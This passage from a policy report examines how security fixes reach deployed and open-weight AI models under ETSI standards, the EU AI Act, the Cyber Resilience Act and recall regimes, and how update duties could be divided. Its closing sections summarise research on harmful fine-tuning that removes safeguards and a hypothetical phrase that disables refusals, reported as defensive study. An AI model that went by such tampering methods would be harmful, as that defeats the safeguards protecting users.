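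A cleaned dataset helps only the models that developers train on it afterwards. Thiel praised the cleaning and said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models" still in circulation. The original Stable Diffusion had 6 million downloads in a month even though Safe Stable Diffusion, the variant Hugging Face recommended, was already available. A fix made by outsiders has to reach users in the same way as one from the developer, and outsiders are even less likely to know who needs it.

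The benefit is therefore greatest for operators who maintain their own systems. Airbnb could apply a public patch to its Qwen models without asking Alibaba, test it on its own support cases and remove it if the answers got worse. But someone using a small company's app will not know that it contains an old fine-tune, and has to rely on the company to find and install the patch.

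## What do present rules require after an AI model is released?

Companies that run downloaded models often have no contract with the developer, so any duty to provide them with a fix has to come from a standard or a law. Several existing rules require someone to correct a faulty AI system, but few set a deadline, and some of the most important ones don't apply yet.

### The European standard for AI security

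ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) is the nearest AI equivalent of the device standard EN 303 645. It is voluntary, and its 13 principles cover an AI system from design to disposal.

ETSI's AI security standard began as the UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, published in January 2025. ETSI turned the code into a technical specification that April and adopted it as a European standard on 8 December. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it. This makes the standard easier to cite in a contract but does not oblige any company to follow it.

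The British wording on updates remained throughout the process. ETSI also published a companion guide, *TR 104 128* (2025), with examples for different kinds of product, including an "open-access" language model.

| Provision | Force | Content | Example for an open-access model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4.1-1 | shall | Developers provide security updates and patches, "where possible", and notify operators, who deliver them to users | Release updates roughly monthly and announce them on community forums |
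| 5.4.1-1.1 | shall | Developers have contingency plans, particularly for when they cannot provide updates | Advise customers with an old version to run it in isolation |
| 5.4.1-2 | should | Developers treat a major update as a new version and repeat the security tests | Invite outside experts to attack the new version |
| 5.4.1-3 | should | Developers help operators evaluate changes | Offer early versions to vetted customers |

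ETSI does not define "where possible", so a developer might argue that a fix is impossible because retraining would cost too much. The standard has no equivalent of the note in EN 303 645 that economic reasons alone do not justify leaving out an update mechanism. *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI*, a British government blog post by Hall, describes the standard's requirements as "clear, testable". An assessor could test whether a developer notifies operators of updates, but would struggle to test whether it could have issued more.

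The AI standard also sets no deadline for a fix and no support period, so a developer could stop fixing a model a month after release without breaking any provision on timing. Its section on "secure end of life" covers only how developers and operators dispose of or transfer their own data and models. EN 303 645 at least requires a manufacturer to publish the date when updates will end.

Developers must also publish hashes of the model components they share, which would let an operator confirm which version it has. If developers cannot resolve a threat, they must tell operators, who must tell users. Operators must announce model updates in advance and re-run evaluations on any released model they intend to use.

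The standard's definition of "developer" includes anyone who adapts a model, so the maker of a fine-tune has the same update duties as the maker of the base model. Websites that only distribute models are probably outside the scheme, since the British code describes organisations that offer models without developing or deploying them as unlikely to be in scope. The standard also covers only security, so a fault like GPT-4o's excessive flattery might not count.

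ETSI warns that some developer provisions are "less applicable" to systems involving open-source models, and refers readers to the companion guide for details. The guide does not exempt open models from updates, and it recommends automatic updates for model weights, using tools that fetch, test and install each new release. These tools would deliver updates to downloaded models, which otherwise lack a way to receive them, but only if operators choose to set the tools up.

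In one of the guide's examples, the maker of a chatbot app patches critical flaws in third-party components within 48 hours, moderate ones within 14 days and minor ones within 30. For the open-access model, ETSI suggests only that the developer agree on timeframes and focus on the most serious flaws. These timeframes are illustrations in a guidance document, so a company that misses them has not breached the standard.

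A separate specification, TS 104 216, is meant to explain how to check whether a company conforms to the new standard. It was still in development when the trade association techUK reported on the standard (*ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*). In January 2026, ETSI (2026) also published a method for checking AI systems continuously, because a single audit provides little information about a system that changes with each update.

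### The EU's power to order a correction

Unlike the ETSI standard, the EU's AI Act is binding. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples such as software that sorts job applications, scores borrowers or assists in robotic surgery.

Under Article 20 of the Act, a provider that has reason to believe its high-risk system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it (Osborne Clarke, 2026, a law firm's copy of the Act with the latest amendments marked). Withdrawal stops further supply. Recall also covers systems that customers already have, and the provider can carry it out by disabling them remotely.

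Under Article 79, a national authority can order the same measures and set a deadline of no more than 15 working days. That is long enough to install a filter or train the existing model further, but training a new model usually takes months. A provider that could fix the problem only by training a new model would have to take the old one off the market in the meantime.

The order can go to any "operator", which under the Act includes the business using the system as well as its maker. A regulator could therefore order a bank to fix or stop using a loan-scoring system that runs on a downloaded copy of Qwen, even though it could not make Alibaba change the copy on the bank's server.

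In July 2026, the European Union amended the Act and postponed the high-risk duties, partly because the supporting technical standards were late.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on systems that generate sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material |
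| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in products such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Duties for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Older high-risk systems are largely exempt from the Act unless their design changes significantly. Under the amended rules, a provider can keep selling new units of an old type after the deadline, as long as the design stays the same. This gives the provider a reason to avoid improvements, because a security fix that required a substantial redesign could bring the whole system under the Act and force the provider to pay for a full assessment.

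The ban that began on 2 December 2026 is an exception because it also covers old systems. It applies to systems designed to produce the banned images, and to systems that can foreseeably produce them without significant technical changes and lack adequate safeguards. Those safeguards include measures "to correct observed or reported misuse", so a company that offers an image generator in Europe needs a way to respond when people get past its safeguards. It is less clear whether the ban applies to a file of weights alone, because it covers AI systems, which include software such as a user interface.

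The amendments also strengthen enforcement. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, now supervises most AI systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model. It can order a correction within a "reasonable period" and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover. A hypothetical company with a turnover of €36.5 billion a year, or €100 million a day, could face penalties of up to €5 million for each day of delay.

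A company under investigation can also offer commitments, which the AI Office can make binding. A promise to patch a certain kind of flaw within ten days could become enforceable this way, but only for that company and only if it helped the company comply with the Act.

### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

A general-purpose model, such as GPT or Llama, can perform many tasks, and other companies build products on it. The EU AI Act places heavier duties on the provider if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses can face a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

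The United States used export controls to cut off two Claude models in June 2026. The EU, by contrast, has a power designed for recalling models, but a recall could not reach copies that people had already downloaded.

Providers can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which independent experts drafted and the Commission approved in 2025. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta, whose Llama models are among the most widely modified, refused.

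The Code's safety chapter covers models with systemic risk. Signatories must tell the AI Office when new information seriously undermines their case that a model's risks are acceptable. They must then add safeguards, restrict the model, or withdraw or recall it if necessary. The Code sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days for reporting serious incidents, depending on the harm, but no deadline for fixing the problem.

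For open-weight models, the Code mostly covers the period before release. Signatories must choose safeguards that suit their planned method of distribution and can withstand attacks such as malicious fine-tuning. They must also protect the weights from theft until they publish them. The Code does not explain how a signatory could recall weights after publication.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (GPAI) is meant to make somebody inside the company responsible for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) identifies four roles that signatories must assign: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. Signatories must also give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power. A fix needs all four, so this requirement could prevent the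 common situation in which a company knows about a flaw but gives no team the means to correct it.

In its guidelines for providers, the European Commission (2025) accepts that a company may not have to retrain a model released before August 2025, or make it unlearn material, if this is impossible or disproportionately burdensome. The company must disclose and justify not doing so.

### When someone who modifies a model becomes responsible

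Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model, for example by fine-tuning it, becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a given model, computing power is roughly proportional to the amount of training text. If a developer trained a model on 15 trillion words, a modifier would have to train it on more than 5 trillion more to become its provider. A typical fine-tune might use 100 million words, or 1/50,000 of that threshold.

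Almost nobody who fine-tunes a model will reach that threshold, so the Act's duties for general-purpose models usually do not apply to them. Those who do reach it are responsible only for their modification. ETSI's standard treats everyone who adapts a model as a developer, but it is voluntary.

The Act imposes stricter duties when someone turns a model into a high-risk product. A company that adapts a general chatbot to screen job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system and has a duty to correct it. The July amendments require the original provider to help by supplying documentation, disclosing known failure modes and giving access for testing. But the original provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

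Component suppliers must also agree in writing with the maker of a high-risk system on the help they will give. The European Union exempts most free and open-source components from this rule, but not general-purpose models. A European company that builds a high-risk product on Qwen would therefore need a written agreement with Alibaba. Companies such as Airbnb have used Qwen without any agreement, so the rule could change current practice considerably. It takes effect with the other high-risk duties.

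### When the Cyber Resilience Act covers an AI model

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires security updates throughout a support period, so it would fill many of these gaps if it covered AI models. Jones Day (2026) expects enforcement authorities to use the Commission's July 2026 guidance on the Act's scope, though the guidance is not binding.

The main test is where the software runs. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the guidance covers software that a user obtains and runs on their own side, such as a phone app, but not software that the user merely accesses remotely. TechInformed adds that the Act covers remote processing designed by the manufacturer, or under its responsibility, if the product needs it to perform one of its functions. Applied to AI, these rules suggest the following:

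- A chatbot that people use through a web browser is outside the Act.
- A phone app with a language model inside it is covered, including the model.
- A camera that sends pictures to its maker's own hosted model to recognise faces is covered together with that model.
- A file of weights that anyone can download for free is a doubtful case.

It is unclear whether the EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers model weights released on their own. The Act defines software as something that consists of computer code, whereas weights are numbers that a separate program reads. The Act's full duties also apply to open-source software only if somebody supplies it commercially. A company that sells a product containing the weights must still handle vulnerabilities in the whole product, including components made by others.

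The Act would thus apply most clearly to AI models inside apps and devices. It leaves out many hosted models, which are the easiest to patch. From December 2027, the maker of a household robot could have to provide five years of security updates for the built-in model, while the provider of a browser-based chatbot would have no such duty under the Act.

According to Linklaters' summary of the draft guidance, anyone who substantially modifies a covered product becomes its manufacturer. A company that fine-tunes the model in a commercial app could therefore have to provide the updates itself. A high-risk AI system that meets certain conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act automatically satisfies the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. The Product Compliance Institute's *Draft Commission guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that more guidance on how the two laws interact may follow.

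### American and Chinese rules

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a report before they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law doesn't require them to repair the model, although a public record of incidents might pressure them to do so.

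China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, binding since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop its service from generating it, correct the problem through measures such as further training, and report to the authorities. A draft from April 2023 gave providers three months to prevent the model from generating the content again, but the final version dropped that deadline. Illegal content in China includes political speech, so the rule also serves censorship.

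China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which reached its third edition in September 2026, is a guidance document. Its first edition, from 2024, warned that security flaws in a base model can pass to models that others build on it.

### Vehicle recalls by remote update

American carmakers must fix dangerous software just as they must fix dangerous brakes. A manufacturer that identifies a safety defect must tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) within five working days. It must notify owners within 60 days of that report and repair the vehicle for free. The right to a free repair lasts 15 years from the vehicle's first sale, and the manufacturer's duty continues even if it files for bankruptcy reorganisation. NHTSA calls the process a recall even if the manufacturer fixes the software remotely.

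In August 2021, NHTSA began investigating Tesla's Autopilot after several cars using it hit stopped emergency vehicles. Autopilot steers and brakes but relies on the driver to stay attentive, and the agency concluded that it did too little to keep drivers' attention on the road. Tesla disagreed, but in December 2023 it recalled just over two million cars and began sending them an update with more prominent warnings. The recall came 28 months after the investigation began, although an over-the-air update can reach a car in days.

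In April 2024 the agency opened a second investigation to check the result, because some updated cars had crashed and its own tests had raised concerns. It also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse that part. Counting delivered updates alone would not have revealed these problems.

Fully automated cars can be quicker to fix because the company that writes the software usually also runs the fleet. In December 2023, two Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix hit the same badly towed pickup truck within minutes of each other. Waymo began installing a fix nine days later and had updated the whole fleet by 12 January, before it filed the recall of 444 vehicles in February.

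NHTSA can enforce these duties because one manufacturer is responsible for each vehicle, every vehicle has an identification number, and states record its owner. Companies must also report certain crashes involving automated driving and tell the agency how many recalled vehicles they have repaired. Downloaded AI models have no register of copies, owners or accidents.

### Medical devices with changes approved in advance

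The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many AI medical products before companies can sell them. A significant change normally requires another review, which can discourage a company from improving a product. In December 2022, Congress allowed companies to submit a "predetermined change control plan" with their application and then make the changes in the plan without applying again.

According to the FDA's guidance, a plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the company will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. In a hypothetical example, a company might plan to retrain a model on images from new scanners and release the new version if it still detects at least 92% of tumours in a fixed set of test scans. The company can release a version that detects 94%, but if the new version detects only 90%, the company has to keep the old one or go back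 to the FDA.

An early case was Caption Guidance, software that shows medical staff how to move an ultrasound probe to get usable pictures of the heart. In one of the studies behind its approval, eight nurses without ultrasound expertise used it to scan 240 patients. The FDA authorised the software in February 2020, almost three years before Congress put plans for future product changes into law, and later singled it out for including such a plan.

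A change plan allows a company to update its product but does not require it to. A separate provision requires updates for devices that contain software and can connect to the internet. For applications submitted since 29 March 2023, companies must provide patches for known unacceptable vulnerabilities on a "reasonably justified regular cycle", and for critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risks "as soon as possible". They must also give the FDA a list of the device's software components.

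The FDA has leverage because it can refuse to let a product onto the market and knows which version it approved. Companies must tell the agency within ten working days about corrections they make to reduce a health risk, and it can order a recall if a device is likely to cause serious harm. A medical product also has a narrow purpose, so the company and the FDA can agree on a pass mark. Agreeing on one would be much harder for a chatbot that answers questions on any subject.

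The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems that keep learning after release. Changes that the provider planned and documented in the initial assessment do not require a new assessment. Providers could use this rule to prepare safety updates in advance, which would reduce the incentive to leave an old design unchanged.

### Comparison of the rules

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline for the fix | Duration | Responsible party | Sanction |
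|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETSI EN 304 223 | A security flaw that the developer can fix | None | Not stated | Developer makes the fix and operator delivers it | None, unless a contract or law adopts the standard |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | The system breaks the Act's rules | "Immediately", or at most 15 working days after an authority's order | No end date | Provider, though authorities can also give orders to businesses using the system | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
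| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The Commission requests a measure, such as reducing a serious systemic risk | None in the Act | No end date | Provider of the model | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act (main duties from December 2027) | A vulnerability in a covered product | "Without delay" | Support period, usually at least five years | Manufacturer | Up to €15 million or 2.5% of turnover |
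| California's frontier AI law | A critical safety incident | None; report due in 15 days or 24 hours | Not stated | Large developer | Up to $1 million per violation |
| China's Interim Measures | The service generates illegal content | "Promptly" | Not stated | Provider of the service | Warnings, correction orders or suspension |
| US vehicle recalls | A safety defect | A reasonable time; report due in five working days | 15 years from first sale for a free repair | Manufacturer | Fines and compulsory recall |
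| US rules for connected medical devices | A known unacceptable or critical vulnerability | Regular cycle, or "as soon as possible" if critical | No fixed number of years | Company that applied for approval | Fines, seizure or court orders |

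## What would make an update policy for AI models enforceable?

A vehicle recall has one responsible manufacturer, but an open-weight model may involve a developer who trains it, a platform that distributes it, someone who fine-tunes it, and an operator who runs the result. A law that required a fix without assigning responsibility for it would let each of them blame the others.

In *Responsibility follows control*, Buytaert (2026) proposes dividing the duties by what each party controls. Dries Buytaert founded Drupal, an open-source system for building websites, and supports open-weight models. He would hold developers responsible for testing and release, distributors for showing where a model came from and keeping its files intact, product builders for what the model can access and do, and users for deliberate misuse. Drupal already divides security work in a similar way. Its security team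 keeps a reported flaw private while preparing a fix, then publishes an advisory and tells site owners to upgrade. The owners are responsible for how they run their sites.

Buytaert writes mainly about harm and release decisions, and his principle needs an addition to work for updates. A developer that publishes its weights gives up control of the copies, so if its duties depended only on present control, publishing would reduce them. An update policy can avoid this by attaching some duties to the release, which the developer controls.

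### The developer

The developer controls the training, the official download page and any corrected version. A law could require the developer, before release, to state a support period, name a contact for reports of flaws, and say who will take over if it closes. After confirming a serious flaw, the developer would have a few days to publish a signed notice. The notice would list the affected files by hash and describe the danger, any temporary protection and any corrected version. The signature would let operators recognise forged notices directing them to malicious files.

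The deadline has to suit the kind of repair, since new weights take much longer to produce than a filter or a small patch. A law could set a short deadline for a first protective measure, let the developer propose a date for new weights, and allow the regulator to challenge that date.

Compliance with the notice duty is fairly easy to check, because researchers who report a flaw can keep a dated copy of their report. A developer could still evade the policy by denying that a behaviour is a flaw, so an outside agency would need the power to confirm reports and publish the notice itself. A developer could also promise only a week of support, but such a short promise would at least warn customers, as would the "no security updates guaranteed" label proposed for IoT devices.

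Small developers cannot promise years of repairs. A university group whose grant ends next summer may have neither the staff nor the computing power to retrain a model in 2029. Buytaert worries that rules only the largest laboratories can satisfy would protect them from competition without necessarily making anyone safer. A law could meet this objection by treating notice and repair as separate duties. Publishing the date when support ends and passing on warnings takes little work, so the law could require both of every developer. Only developers that sell their models, or whose models exceed a set level of capability, would also have to repair them.

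A small developer can also hand over its duties more easily than a camera maker can. Its successor needs control of the download page and the key for signing notices, but it can change the model without a firmware key because the weights are already public.

### The hosting platform

A platform such as Hugging Face controls the page where people find a model and the server they download it from. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes distribution platforms and the businesses that deploy models as "the main remaining levers" once a developer has released the weights.

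A law could require the platform to show a warning on every affected version, on exact copies with the same hash, and on derivatives that name the model as their base. The platform could also email account holders who had downloaded the file and send the warning to programs that fetch it automatically. For the most severe flaws, the platform would block new downloads except by approved researchers. If the owner deleted a model, the warning would stay at the old address. Under this rule, people who looked for Stable Diffusion 1.5 after Runway removed it would have found an explanation and a link to a safer model.

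Anyone can open a web page to check that it carries a public warning, and a regulator can try to download a model file to check that it is blocked. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* notes that halting downloads can slow a model's spread, and that a safer replacement can help make the old version obsolete.

Uploaders can evade these measures by renaming the model, converting its weights to another format so that the hash changes, or moving it to a site abroad. MacCarthy (2026) argues in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that an American ban on models that fail safety tests could still reach Hugging Face and the large cloud companies. He sees offshore services as the main gap and wants cooperation with China to close it. A critic he quotes objects that a ban would stop only legitimate companies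 and researchers, while bad actors abroad would download the weights anyway. This objection is weaker against an update policy, because legitimate companies that unknowingly run a flawed version are among the operators the policy most needs to reach.

Blocking downloads has a drawback, however. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that closing access, on its own, moves the security problem to places that are less visible and harder to govern. People who get a blocked file elsewhere will not see the platform's warning, so for moderate flaws it may be better to keep the file available with a prominent notice.

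### The maker of a fine-tune

The maker of a fine-tune decides whether it receives a fix made to the base model. A law could require makers to identify the exact parent version by its hash when they publish. After a security notice about the parent, they would have perhaps 30 days to rebuild the fine-tune, patch it or mark it as unmaintained. A hobbyist could tick a box to mark it as unmaintained, but a company still selling the fine-tune would have to rebuild or patch it.

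Present records of which models derive from which are too poor to enforce an update policy. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) traced licences along chains from training datasets through models to applications. In 91,067 of 232,270 chains (39%), an item with an unknown licence led to one with a definite licence label. Only 7.1% of Hugging Face models had their training datasets listed in the field provided. These figures concern licences and datasets, but a record of a model's parent also depends on someone choosing to fill in a form correctly.

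A maker might leave the parent model blank, name a false one or abandon the account. Researchers can sometimes infer a model's parent from its weights, so a platform could check this when someone uploads a model. Tse and colleagues note that a determined person can defeat these techniques, though they make anonymous misuse harder. If a maker did not respond to a notice within 30 days, the platform could itself mark the fine-tune as unmaintained.

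### The operator

Only the operator can replace a downloaded copy that is already running. A law could require banks, hospitals and government suppliers, which already have regulators, to list the models they use, subscribe to security notices and deal with serious flaws by a deadline. The American orders to replace old routers depend on a similar inventory.

An inspector could compare the hash of the model file in use with the hash in the update notice, then test the model for the flaw. An operator might show the inspector a corrected copy while serving customers from the old one, so the inspector should also run some tests through the public product without warning. None of this would work for models run by private individuals, because no one inspects them.

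Forced updates can break products. Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about AI, counts avoiding updates that break "carefully tested prompts" among the biggest benefits of running your own model. Researchers may also need exactly the same weights to repeat an experiment.

A law can allow for both by requiring operators to remove the danger rather than install the latest version. They could add a filter, switch off the affected feature, patch the old weights or replace the model. Researchers could keep the old version on an isolated machine. A measure should count as a fix only if the flaw no longer appears in tests, so that operators can't claim a useless filter is enough.

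### The danger of a compulsory update channel

A stricter law could require every copy to accept updates from a central source and stop working without them. This would reach operators who ignore notices, but it would also give whoever controlled the source power over every copy. Someone who stole the key used to sign updates could distribute a malicious version, and a government could order the developer to make the model refuse political questions.

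*The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes safeguards for a comparable power, restrictions built into AI chips:

- several countries must agree before anyone activates a restriction;
- public logs record every action;
- independent civil society groups carry out audits;
- the power expires unless the authorities renew it.

Public logs would suit model updates because operators could confirm that everyone had received the same file. Requiring three of five keyholders to sign each update would prevent a thief with two keys from approving one, but an emergency fix would have to wait for a third signature, and the loss of three keys would stop updates altogether.

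Even with these safeguards, a compulsory channel would do little about deliberate misuse, since anyone with the weights can run them in a program that ignores the central source. Law-abiding operators would bear most of the risk of the channel being abused. It would be safer to send notices centrally and leave installation to operators, who can test a new version and return to the old one if it fails. Some operators will be slow, so those with regulators need a deadline.

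### Licences that asked users to update

Some developers have tried to require updates by contract. The OpenRAIL licences allow people to use and modify a model but prohibit certain harmful uses. Clause 7 of CompVis's *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), the licence for the first versions of Stable Diffusion, requires users to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version.

This clause seems to have had little effect, since version 2.0 of Stable Diffusion did not displace version 1.5. People who stayed with the older version had not necessarily broken the licence, because "reasonable" is open to interpretation. They could also argue that version 2.0, which Stability AI had trained separately, was a different model from Runway's version 1.5. The licence for version 2.0, the *CreativeML Open RAIL++-M License* (2022), dropped the duty to use the latest version.

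Google's terms for its Gemma models have changed in a similar direction. In February 2024, they included the sentence "you must make reasonable efforts to use the latest version of Gemma", which prompted Willison's complaint. Google revised the terms on 1 April 2024, and The Decoder's *Google updates and expands its open source Gemma AI model family* reported that Gemma 1.1 came with "more flexible usage terms". Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* (2026) still apply to a list of older models, but Gemma 4 is licensed under Apache 2.0 (Willison, 2026), a standard open-source licence that contains no duty to update.

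Other OpenRAIL licences claim a power the licensor may be unable to use. The licence of BigCode, a project that built open models for programming, reserves the right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", according to the copy in ScanCode LicenseDB. But the licensor has no connection to a downloaded file, so it can't restrict misuse remotely.

Enforcement is up to the licensor. According to the guidance on the *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, an earlier licence in the same family, restrictions deter misuse even without active enforcement because the licensor could always act. This deterrent is weak for an update clause because a licensor usually cannot see which version a private operator runs.

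Licence terms also tend to disappear as people modify models. In *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) examined about 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories and traced 133,812 descendants of 1,916 original models whose licences prohibited harmful uses. The share of descendants that still showed such a restriction halved every 1.31 steps of derivation. At that rate, about 59% of direct derivatives would still show the restriction, as would 35% of models two steps away and 20% of those three steps away.

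Xu and colleagues found that public records showed which terms applied for only 38% of direct derivatives and 9% of models seven steps away. They studied restrictions on use, not update clauses. A legal duty can survive when a model's page no longer mentions it, but people are unlikely to follow a duty they do not know about.

The researchers also simulated rules that a platform could adopt. Copying a parent model's terms to its derivatives made no difference when the platform applied the rule to fewer than half of the models with missing records. Many of those models had no ancestor with clear terms to copy. Requiring declared terms for every model, and assuming strict terms where there was nothing to inherit, worked better. Without any new rule, the share of models with usable records fell below a fifth by the seventh step. When the platform applied the declaration rule to 75% of the models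 with missing records, that drop took about 20 steps on average, with individual simulations ranging from 8 steps to more than 30.

An update policy could use the same kind of default. If a maker left the parent field blank, the platform would label the model unmaintained, which would give makers a reason to fill it in.

### One flaw in four copies

The following example uses invented deadlines and numbers. A developer discovers that a short phrase switches off its model's refusals. The developer publishes a signed notice, a filter that blocks the phrase, and a patch for the weights. There are four copies of the model: one on the developer's own servers, one on a cloud company's service, one fine-tuned version that a business runs itself, and one downloaded by someone who gave no name.

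| Copy | Who can change it | What the policy requires | How to check | Result after 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted copy | The developer | Filter within 3 days | Outsiders try the phrase | Safe |
| Cloud copy | The cloud company | Filter within 7 days, including for customers who pinned an old version | Outsiders try the phrase on the cloud service | Safe if the policy binds the cloud company |
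| Business's fine-tune | The business | Filter within 7 days, then a patch or rebuild within 30 | An inspector checks the file and tests the product | Safe if the notice arrives and the business acts |
| Anonymous download | An unknown person | Nothing that anyone can enforce | Nobody can | Probably still vulnerable |

The business receives the notice because it named the parent model when it registered its fine-tune. If it had bought the fine-tune from a contractor who didn't name the parent model, it might never have heard of the flaw. The business also has to test the patch on its own product, in case the fine-tune starts refusing ordinary customers' requests.

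If everything goes well, the policy fixes three of the four copies. This does little to stop deliberate misuse, because a determined attacker will choose the fourth, but it can greatly reduce accidental harm. Suppose the flaw made the model recommend the wrong dose of a medicine. If the hosted copy gave 900,000 answers a day, the cloud copy 90,000, the fine-tune 9,900 and the anonymous download 100, fixing the first three would protect 99.99% of the answers.

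### Stricter tests and staged release

An update deadline can't be enforced on people who download a model anonymously, so the developer has to protect the model before releasing it. Tse and colleagues' framework, published in November 2026, starts from this problem. Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, wrote the framework with Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models.

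The framework treats a model as dangerous at a lower level of capability if the developer plans to publish its weights. The provider of a hosted model can reduce some risks by monitoring use and closing accounts. An open-weight developer has to assume that a skilled team will remove the safeguards and share the modified model with people who could not have removed them themselves. The developer should therefore also test, before release, what such a team could make the model do after fine-tuning.

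The results place the model in one of three zones:

- **Green:** The risk is broadly acceptable, even after harmful modification, and the developer can publish the weights.
- **Yellow:** The developer restricts access or releases the model in stages.
- **Red:** The developer suspends or postpones the release.

If new evidence moves a published model into the red zone, the framework relies on platforms and other parties to respond.

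Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 model in stages. Selected security partners tested it first, then more people gained access through a hosted service, and Z.AI published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. While a model is available only as a hosted service, a fix can still reach every user. A law could require developers to keep a model at this stage for at least 90 days, for example, and to correct any serious flaw found in that time before publishing its weights. A regulator could easily check the dates. However, some flaws take longer to emerge. Stanford researchers reported the abuse images in Stable Diffusion's training data more than a year after the model's release.

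The framework is voluntary and would be hard to enforce as written. It sets no numerical threshold for open-weight models and relies on developers' "holistic judgment" of what the model can do, who is likely to misuse it, in what settings people will run it, and how well society could cope. Tse and colleagues accept that different developers may reach different conclusions about the same model. A law would need to specify a test, a pass mark and an independent assessor.

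An update policy would also have to set how much evidence justifies blocking a release. Buytaert would require clear evidence that the release would make mass-casualty or similarly severe harm much easier, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. In July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model had reached that level, though he expected one eventually would. Requiring a hosted period before release is easier to justify than a ban, because it only delays publication.

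### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

A developer can also try to keep a model from learning dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*, using biology knowledge that could be relevant to weapons. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Some models learned from the full collection of text and others from filtered versions.

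The strictest filter removed documents containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. A gentler version used a second program to review flagged documents and restore harmless ones in the final stage. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge, using up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added later. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid the added safeguards but did not restore the filtered knowledge. Filtering may therefore also protect against accidental damage from ordinary fine-tuning.

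The experiments used small models that were less capable than other open models of their size, and the researchers measured knowledge with test questions, not practical ability. The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone included it in a prompt. None of the defences withstood an attack that combined such information with fine-tuning. Filtering seems to work better for specialised facts than for general tendencies, such as producing abusive language.

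O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run thousands. They think good training data may be the greater obstacle, since the dataset and tests they used cost over $200,000 to make. That cost would deter an amateur more than a government.

Other experiments also support intervening early. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that, in models with 1.8 billion weights, restoring medical knowledge took 13 times as much text after individual words were removed from the training data as after a common unlearning method was used. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with occasional training steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text. In their largest model, with about a billion weights, this raised the amount of text needed to restore the knowledge about 20-fold, from 0.10 million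 to 2.09 million tokens. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the model's original training data, so the attack still required little training.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) retested the *Deep Ignorance* models in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* and found that the advantage of filtering could disappear or reverse. Proof of filtering is therefore not enough to show that a model is safe, so a regulator should have independent experts attack the finished model before release and report how much effort they needed.

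### Partly protected weights

Another approach leaves most of a model open to modification but protects a small part that helps keep it safe. *Gradient Immunity* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents a component that works like a one-way gate. Information passes through normally when the model answers a question, but when someone trains the model on a harmful example, the gate blocks the signal that would adjust the earlier weights, so the model learns little from the example.

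The researchers fine-tuned a Qwen model and a Llama model on 100 harmful examples. Without the gate, the share of successful attacks on one test rose from 4% to 55% for Qwen and from 1% to 74% for Llama. With the gate, it stayed at 4% and 1%. On a harder set of examples, the gate also blocked 21% of the safe examples for Qwen and 31% for Llama, which would make legitimate fine-tuning less effective.

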